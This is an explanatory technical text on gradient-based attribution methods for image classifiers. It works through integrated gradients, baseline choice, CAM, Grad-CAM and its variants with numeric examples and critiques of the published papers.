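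Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) suggest one possible cause in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can rely on just one of them. Independent noise makes them less similar, which may spread the importance more evenly among them.

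Averaging over small changes does little to fix saturation. For example, suppose the score is $S = \min(x, 1)$ and its only pixel has the value $x = 2$. The score stays at 1 unless the pixel drops below 1, which noise of 0.2 almost never causes. The average gradient is therefore practically zero, even though setting the pixel to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a solution to saturation in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method, integrated gradients, also averages gradients, but over a path of images that starts far away from the photograph. The path begins at a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$. With a black baseline, the picture simply gets brighter. The attribution of pixel $i$ is its difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along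 the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the output to be explained, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For $S = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the pixel's value along the path is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is how much the pixel raised the score. The gradient and gradient × input at $x = 2$ are both 0.

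Attributions from integrated gradients always add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point on the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

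Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. The output must be continuous, but it can have sharp bends, such as those of a ReLU.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of steps. With five steps, the gradients in the one-pixel example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, we need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral. Each step requires computing another gradient.

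DeepLIFT also uses a reference input and can detect saturated features. Sundararajan and colleagues object that it may give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same attributions, because the gradient depends only on the function a network computes.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. Suppose the score is the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, and both pixels go from 0 to 1. On the straight path they rise together and get 0.5 each. If pixel 1 rises first, the score reaches 1 before pixel 2 changes, so pixel 1 gets 1 and pixel 2 gets 0. Both divisions satisfy completeness because they sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight path because it treats pixels with identical roles and values equally, and they prove that no other single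 path always does so.

Averaging over several paths can also treat such pixels equally, but give different results from integrated gradients. If the score is the smaller of two pixels with values 1 and 3, integrated gradients from black gives all the credit to the pixel with value 1, because that pixel is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, averages over every order in which the pixels could change from their baseline values, and gives each pixel half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

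Integrated gradients and gradient × input agree for a ReLU network without biases, as Wang and colleagues note in their review. In such a network, multiplying all the pixels by 0.5 also multiplies the score by 0.5, so the gradient stays the same along the whole path from zero. The capped score can saturate only because its formula contains a constant.

In an ordinary network, much of the attribution may come from very dark images. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the Inception V4 network's output for the correct class along the path from a black image to a photograph. The output rose quickly near the start and then flattened, so the large gradients came from images still close to black. Few training photographs are this dark, and it is hard to know how well the network's behaviour on these images explains its response to the full photograph.

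The method has nevertheless helped to find a real flaw in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry network and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They investigated and found that the attributions accurately reflected the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

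### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero. Suppose a network recognises a black ball on a white background from the contrast between them, and its score is max(0, background − ball). The background has a brightness of 1 and the ball 0, so the score is 1. Any uniform image has a score of 0 and could serve as the baseline:

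| Baseline | Attribution of the background | Attribution of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 1 |

Each row satisfies completeness. The photograph differs from a black image in its white background and from a white image in its ball. None of the three results is a mistake, but the first and last give opposite impressions of whether the network used the ball.

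The same thing happens with real photographs. Sturmfels and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for a skin-cancer classifier because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the method would have given the lesion itself no importance.

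Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image or random noise. A near-zero score isn't enough, because a photograph with tiny, carefully chosen changes can also score zero, and the attributions would then partly describe that photograph. They preferred black to noise because it shows edges more cleanly. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) objects that a black image is usually far from the training data, and doubts that any single baseline can suit every image and also stay close to the data.

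Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value, so no pixel matches it. But this image contains a lot of information about the original, which makes it a poor representation of missing information.
- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way that people find natural. It gives little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours, such as those in the middle of a smooth surface.
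- Random noise favours no particular colour, but some pixels will match it by chance. Averaging the attributions over many noisy baselines reduces this problem.

Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws many baselines at random from the training images and averages the results, so no colour is automatically unimportant. In the ball example, averaging over one black and one white baseline gives 0.5 to the ball and 0.5 to the background. The attributions now add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baselines, but the calculation needs more samples to become accurate. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background.

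Some researchers look for a baseline that suits each image. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which uses an image generator to edit a medical image until the classifier's output is near zero but the image still looks plausible. The comparison is easy to understand, although the attributions also depend on what the generator changed. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline that resembles the training data and lies on the boundary between two classes. The attributions then explain what moved the decision towards one class, rather than what produced the whole score.

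Others have changed the path instead. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important pixels first, rather than brightening all of them together, and its attributions for a picture of a flower pot have less noise outside the object. A different path doesn't solve the problem of the black ball, because the ball can stay black on any path from black to the photograph, and a pixel that never changes gets no attribution.

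Experiments have not settled which baseline is best. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels that ranked highest with each baseline, and measured how far the correct class's score fell. When they replaced these pixels with an average value, baselines of training images and uniform noise did better than most others. When they blurred the pixels instead, the blurred baseline did equally well. Any such test has to define a missing pixel, and may favour baselines that use the same definition.

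## How Grad-CAM turns a layer's activations into a class heatmap

The methods described so far propagate the gradient of the class score back to the input pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer. It combines that layer's channels into one heatmap with a weighted sum, and uses the gradient only to set the weights.

### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM needs no gradients, but it only works on networks that end in global average pooling, where each class score is a weighted sum of the channels' averages. Researchers originally used global average pooling to reduce overfitting, but Zhou and colleagues noticed that it also makes the positions a score came from easy to work out.

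Suppose the last layer has just two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. One responds to a cat in the top left of the picture and the other to a dog in the bottom right:

$$A^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cat channel's average is 1 and the dog channel's is 0.5. If the class "cat" has a weight of 2 for the cat channel and −4 for the dog channel, its score is 2 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. If the class "dog" has weights of −1 and 6, its score is −1 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 2.

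Averaging seems to discard the positions, but the network would get the same scores if it weighted the channels first and averaged afterwards. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Then

$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

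The inner sum on the right has one value for each position. This grid of values is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the maps are

$$M^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their averages are 0 and 2, the same as the scores. Zhou and colleagues leave out the factor 1/Z, so their maps add up to the score. They also set the biases of the final layer to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy.

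CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer, since only averaging and a weighted sum come after it. The division among pixels is less exact. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image, which assigns each value to the pixels at the same place. But a deep unit's receptive field is usually much wider than its grid cell, so a bright cell may partly reflect image content next to it.

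Maps of the same photograph can differ between classes. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

Many networks of the time lacked the structure that CAM needs. AlexNet and VGG-16 had several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so weighting the channels first would not give the same score. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a single layer of class weights. They then retrained the networks on 1.3 million images.

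The new networks classified images less accurately. The percentage of images whose top predicted class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. More fundamentally, a map of the altered network does not explain the original one.

*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) points out that ResNets don't need this change, because only one linear layer follows their global average pooling.

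### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2017; journal version 2019), wanted to make similar maps for networks as they are, without changing or retraining them. A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight that connects a channel to a class. They used the gradient to estimate one:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activations $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, after its ReLU.
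2. Choose a class and backpropagate its score $S_c$ as far as this layer. This gives a gradient for every unit in every channel.
3. Average the gradients within each channel to get its weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the results together, and set negative values to zero with a ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

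5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale its values for display.

In the example with two channels, suppose the gradient of the cat score is 0.5 at every position in the cat channel and −1 at every position in the dog channel. The averages are then also 0.5 and −1, and the weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

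The final map highlights the cat in the top left and leaves the dog dark.

The weight $\alpha^c_k$ estimates how strongly channel $k$ affects the class score, but it is the same at every position, so all the spatial information in the heatmap comes from the activations. These have already passed through a ReLU and are never negative, so only channels with negative weights can contribute negative values to the heatmap.

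Selvaraju and colleagues call $\alpha^c_k$ a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer. The method treats that part of the network as a weighted sum of the channels, although it may contain ReLUs and several layers of weights. This approximation can fail for the same reason as gradient × input: the gradient may change as an activation falls to zero. But fewer layers come after the last convolutional layer than after the pixels, so this can happen in fewer places.

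"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" justifies the final ReLU as a way to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. It describes these as pixels whose intensity should be increased to raise the class score. This is inaccurate, because a high value on the map means that a channel with a positive weight is active there. If the channel responds to black fur, brightening those pixels could lower the score.

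Step 5 enlarges the map using bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring cells gradually. Halfway between cells with values of 2 and 0, for example, the enlarged map has a value of 1. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM heatmaps come mostly from this interpolation and contain no information about detail finer than a cell.

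Rescaling also removes information. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), a shorter workshop paper, describes rescaling a CAM map to values between 0 and 1. If one does this separately for each map, a class with very weak evidence can have a heatmap as bright as that of a class with strong evidence. In an extreme example from the journal version, tiny changes to a picture of a cat and a dog made VGG-16 give "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, although the probability of "boxer" was about 10⁻²⁰. The paper presents this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such changes, but it also means that we cannot judge from a clear bright patch whether the network gives the class more than a negligible probability.

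Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, so it takes much less computation than occlusion. It also works on many existing networks, and researchers in other fields have adopted it widely. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists applications to armyworm pests, microscopic algae, and jets of gas and liquid.

### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM

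On a network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of class weights, Grad-CAM's weighted sum is the same as CAM's map, apart from a constant factor. To prove this, let $F^k$ be the average of channel $k$:

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k$$

If a single activation in channel $k$ rises by a small amount, the channel's average rises by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w^c_k$ times the rise in the average. The gradient is therefore the same at every position:

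$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Averaging $Z$ equal numbers does not change them, so

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} M^c_{ij}$$

The gradients in the example were chosen to fit this result. The weights for the class "cat" were 2 and −4, and dividing them by the number of positions, four, gives gradients of 0.5 and −1. Grad-CAM's weighted sum therefore has values of 2 and −2, a quarter of the 8 and −8 in CAM's map.

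*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) derives the same gradient and notes that rescaling the map removes the constant. The only remaining difference is Grad-CAM's ReLU. Without it, the values of Grad-CAM's map add up to the class score on this kind of network if there are no biases. In the example, 2 and −2 add up to the cat score of 0. With the ReLU, the map adds up to 2, so a reader could not tell from the heatmap alone that the evidence from the dog had cancelled out the evidence from the cat.

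The proof needs no experiment, but its result can be checked on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that already has the structure CAM needs. Selvaraju and colleagues list a top-1 localisation error of 60.09% for both CAM and Grad-CAM. This error is the share of images for which the top class is wrong or a box drawn from its heatmap is in the wrong place. The two figures match, as the proof predicts, but they may not be independent. Zhou and colleagues had already published the same figure for CAM on this network. They drew their boxes around values above 20% of the map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues describe a threshold of 15%. Separate measurements with different thresholds would probably not agree to the second decimal place, so the later table may repeat the earlier result.

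For other networks, the proof shows only that Grad-CAM is a reasonable extension of CAM. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so the gradients within a channel are generally not equal. Grad-CAM still replaces them with their average, so its map no longer divides the class score exactly among positions.

### Testing the design choices

Selvaraju and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and measured the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet's validation images:

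| Version | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Maximum of the gradients instead of their average | 59.96% |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at the ReLUs | 59.14% |
| Deconvolution's rule at the ReLUs | 83.95% |

These figures appear to come from a single crop of each image, so they can be compared with each other but not with the 56.51% that the paper reports for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 in its main comparison.

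Removing the final ReLU raised the error by 15 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues say that negative values indicate confusion between several classes in the image, and that without the ReLU the map sometimes highlights more than the chosen class. It's not obvious why this would affect the boxes so much, because if a box surrounds the values above 15% of the maximum, negative values fall outside it with or without the ReLU.

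The rescaling may be responsible. Suppose the program first stretches each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The example without a ReLU then becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three of the four cells are now above 0.15, and a box around them covers the whole image. With the ReLU, only the top left cell is above the threshold. If this is what happened, much of the 15-point difference comes from how the program turned maps into boxes.

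Taking absolute values of the gradients slightly reduced the error, but it makes the maps less specific to the class. In the example, the weights become 0.5 and 1, and the map for "cat" has a value of 2 on both the cat and the dog. The localisation test rarely penalises this because most ImageNet photographs show objects of only one labelled class, so a method can do well by finding the main object, whatever class one asks about. The small reduction in error is not a good reason to prefer absolute gradients.

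Replacing the average gradient with the maximum made a difference of only 0.31 points. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that a maximum is more vulnerable to noise, which is plausible, but such a small gap is weak evidence for it.

The results for the two modified backward passes are harder to explain. Deconvolution's rule gave by far the worst boxes, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that negative gradients carry important information about the class. But blocking negative signals cannot be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation also blocks them and its error was slightly lower than that of the full method. A more likely cause is that deconvolution also lets signals through ReLUs that were off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation's rule did make the maps less class-specific in the example they show, which the localisation test would again mostly miss.

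### Why the last convolutional layer is the usual choice

The formulas work for any convolutional layer, but *Combi-CAM* (2026) notes that people typically apply Grad-CAM only to the last one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected this layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. Earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, and the fully connected layers after it have no spatial grid to map.

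The Grad-CAM paper compares maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The best-looking maps usually came from the deepest convolutional layer, and the maps got progressively worse at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM correctly located both a cat and a dog throughout the last group of layers, whose grids are all the same size, but failed in earlier groups. The map usually changed only a little between neighbouring layers, and changed more where the network shrinks its grid.

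The method's single weight per channel helps to explain this. Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog only if different channels respond to them. In an early layer, a channel that detects edges may be active on both animals, for example with activations of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Whatever weight this channel gets, its contribution will be twice as large at the cat as at the dog, with the same sign. A map for "dog" made from this channel alone would either highlight the cat more strongly than the dog or highlight nothing. Using many channels can help, but only to the extent that some respond more to one animal than to the other.

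Deep layers produce low-resolution heatmaps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives typical sizes of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for the last layer, compared with 56 × 56 for an earlier one. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell is therefore 32 or 16 pixels wide for the last layer and 4 pixels wide for the earlier one. Enlarging the deep maps introduces artefacts and hides fine detail. The early maps show edges and textures, but they are often noisy and less specific to the class.

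Zhou and colleagues had found the same trade-off with CAM. They removed the last few convolutional layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged its final grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, then added their own layer and retrained the network. Its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but its localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%. They attribute the original network's worse localisation to its coarse grid. This is likely, although retraining and the new layer may also have contributed.

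### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map may show that the evidence for "tiger cat" comes from the cat without showing which features of the cat matter. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. In the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, a pixel with a guided backpropagation value of 0.6 and a Grad-CAM value of 0.5 gets 0.3, and any pixel with a Grad-CAM value of zero gets zero.

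In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, guided backpropagation highlights both animals for either class. Multiplying this result by the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" removes the dog and leaves a sharp picture of the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. Using deconvolution instead of guided backpropagation gives similar results, but with more artefacts.

Guided backpropagation barely depends on the class, so the fine detail in the combined picture would look much the same for any class whose Grad-CAM map covers the cat. Grad-CAM provides the class-specific part, but it is too coarse to separate the stripes from the fur between them. Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that the picture identifies the stripes as important for predicting "tiger cat" is therefore too strong. The picture's sharpness may make people more confident in the explanation than the calculation justifies.

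Guided Grad-CAM is still convenient for studying mistakes, because one can compare the maps for the predicted class and the correct one. In one of the workshop paper's examples, VGG-16 labelled a picture of a volcano "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, while the map for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. Both labels reasonably fit the picture, so the error was partly due to ImageNet accepting only one correct label per image.

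### The negated gradient and "counterfactual" maps

The ReLU hides the regions that count against a class. To show these regions instead, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient before averaging:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} -\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The remaining steps stay the same. In the example, the weights for "cat" become −0.5 and 1, and the map becomes

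$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the sign of every weight reversed, the map highlights the dog. Every value in the weighted sum also changes sign, so this map shows the values that the ReLU removed from the original map. A single backward pass can provide both maps, with positive and negative values displayed in different colours.

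Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it highlights should make the network more confident in the class. The method predicts this from the gradient, without removing the dog or running the network on the altered picture. In the example, setting the dog channel to zero would raise the cat score by 2 if the gradient stayed at −1. This is exact on a network with global average pooling, but on VGG-16 the gradient could change as the channel falls to zero. Painting the dog out of the photograph differs from zeroing the dog channel, because it could also affect the channels that respond to the cat.

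### Explaining captions and answers to questions

Grad-CAM can start from any score that has a gradient with respect to a convolutional layer's activations. The score can be for a class or for a piece of text, so Grad-CAM can also explain models that produce text about an image.

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning model that used VGG-16 to process the image and another network to write the caption one word at a time. They replaced the class score with the caption's log probability and backpropagated it to VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The caption's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so the gradient combines the effects of all the words. For a caption that mentioned kites and people, the map highlighted every kite and person, even though they were small. For one that mentioned a man and a pizza, it highlighted both but not a nearby woman,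 whom the caption didn't mention.

Grad-CAM can also start from a single word, such as "bike" or "bench", at its place in the caption. The heatmaps in the published examples match the objects well, but in a test on 1,000 images the brightest point lay on the right kind of object only 30.0% of the time.

Models that answer questions about images are even closer to ordinary classifiers, because they typically choose from about 1,000 possible answers, each with its own score. Grad-CAM can use the score of any chosen answer in place of $S_c$. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

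The question also affects the map. In this model, a fully connected layer turns the image into 1,024 numbers, and the model multiplies each by a number computed from the question. Suppose an answer's score included the term 3 × image number × question number. The term's gradient with respect to the image number would be 3 × question number, which is 6 if the question number is 2 and −3 if it is −1. The same channel of the same image can therefore count for an answer after one question and against it after another.

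## Where Grad-CAM's averaging fails, and the variants that replace it

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions. If the gradients differ from place to place, the average can hide a channel that matters. Suppose a layer has one channel, with these activations and gradients:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

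The activation in the top left raises the class score and the one in the bottom right lowers it. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient keeps both effects:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging can also cause the opposite error. If the gradient is 1 in the top left and 0 everywhere else, the average is 0.25, and Grad-CAM gives a value of 1 to both the top left and the bottom right. The two places look equally important, although small changes in the bottom right have no effect on the score. This error is harder to notice than a blank map because the heatmap looks reasonable.

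Neither error can occur at the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling, because all the gradients within a channel are equal there. They can occur in VGG-16 and at earlier layers of most networks.

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods and observes that most differ in how they weight the channels, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

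### Keeping gradients local: HiResCAM and LayerCAM

The simplest change is to leave out the averaging. Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient and then add up the channels:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

This is gradient × activation, the hidden-layer version of gradient × input. It needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM.

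Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM reflects the calculation of the class score if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Let $w^c_{kij}$ be that layer's weight for channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, and $b_c$ its bias. Then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w^c_{kij}$$

The gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM's value at each position is exactly what that position adds to the score. If the bottom right activation in the example were 2 instead of 4, the score without a bias would be 4 − 2 = 2. HiResCAM would give values of 4 and −2, which also add up to 2, while Grad-CAM's map would still be blank.

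HiResCAM's guarantee concerns the net effect of each position. If one channel adds 4 points at a position and another subtracts 4, the map is zero there, although the network used both channels at that position. The usual final ReLU also hides every position with a negative total.

The guarantee gives HiResCAM a provable advantage over Grad-CAM only in networks where the convolutional layers are followed by a single fully connected layer that takes every position as a separate input. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, so HiResCAM at their last convolutional layer gives the same map as Grad-CAM and CAM. VGG-16 and AlexNet have several fully connected layers, and for these Draelos and Carin have no guarantee for either method. To compare the methods, they therefore removed global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121.

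They measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used, on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a photograph dataset with 20 labelled classes. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but it had to be, because they took the true locations from the same proof. The experiment therefore measures how much the two methods differ, but the reason to prefer HiResCAM is the proof.

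Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted areas to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. For pictures of dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's area bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's bigger in 14%. Step-by-step calculations for one image suggested that averaging had given more weight to channels that covered more of the object. Grad-CAM's heatmap for that image looked better but was less accurate. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

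LayerCAM also keeps the gradients local, but sets the negative ones to zero before multiplying:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right) A^k_{ij}\right)$$

In the opening example, LayerCAM gives 4 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. Where one channel adds 4 points and another subtracts 4, LayerCAM gives 4 and HiResCAM gives 0. LayerCAM therefore shows where there is some evidence for the class, even if there is stronger evidence against it at the same position, and its values do not add up to the score.

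In *LayerCAM*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) wanted more precise object locations than the small final grid provides. Earlier layers have finer grids, and local gradients help there because they can separate the edges of a dog from the edges of a fence, even if the same channel responds to both. *Combi-CAM* describes LayerCAM as taking the maximum over maps from different stages of the network. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all of these maps, so they require little extra computation. But Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if they don't target the class well.

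### Reweighting positive gradients: Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, studied images that contain several objects of the same class. In their example, three channels each detect a different part or view of an object, and they are active at 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 positions in a grid. The activation and the gradient are both 1 at these positions and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's averaging gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The object that activates only two positions almost disappears from the heatmap, although each of its active units affects the score as strongly as any other active unit.

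This can only happen if the objects activate different channels. If two similar dogs activate the same channel equally, they get the same brightness from that channel, because it has only one weight.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

In the illustration, Chattopadhyay and colleagues divide each gradient by the sum of the gradients in its channel, which gives all three channels a weight of 1. The published method uses a more complicated formula, which comes from taking second and third derivatives of the exponential of the class score, $Y_c = e^{S_c}$. These reduce to ordinary gradients, so one backward pass is enough. Where the gradient is not zero, the formula simplifies to

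$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several mistakes in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. It has only one equation per class for many unknown $\alpha$ values, which isn't enough to determine them. It also treats the $\alpha$ values as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$, when the correct answer is $\alpha = x$.

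A formula with a faulty derivation could still work, but they found that most of its $\alpha$ values hardly vary in practice. For one image in VGG-16, most values of the second term in the denominator lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so $\alpha$ was usually close to 1/2. They found the same concentration around 1/2 over 10,000 images. Here is what this does to the three channels, with each weight divided by that of the first channel:

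| Active positions | Grad-CAM | Intended weights | Published formula | $\alpha$ fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

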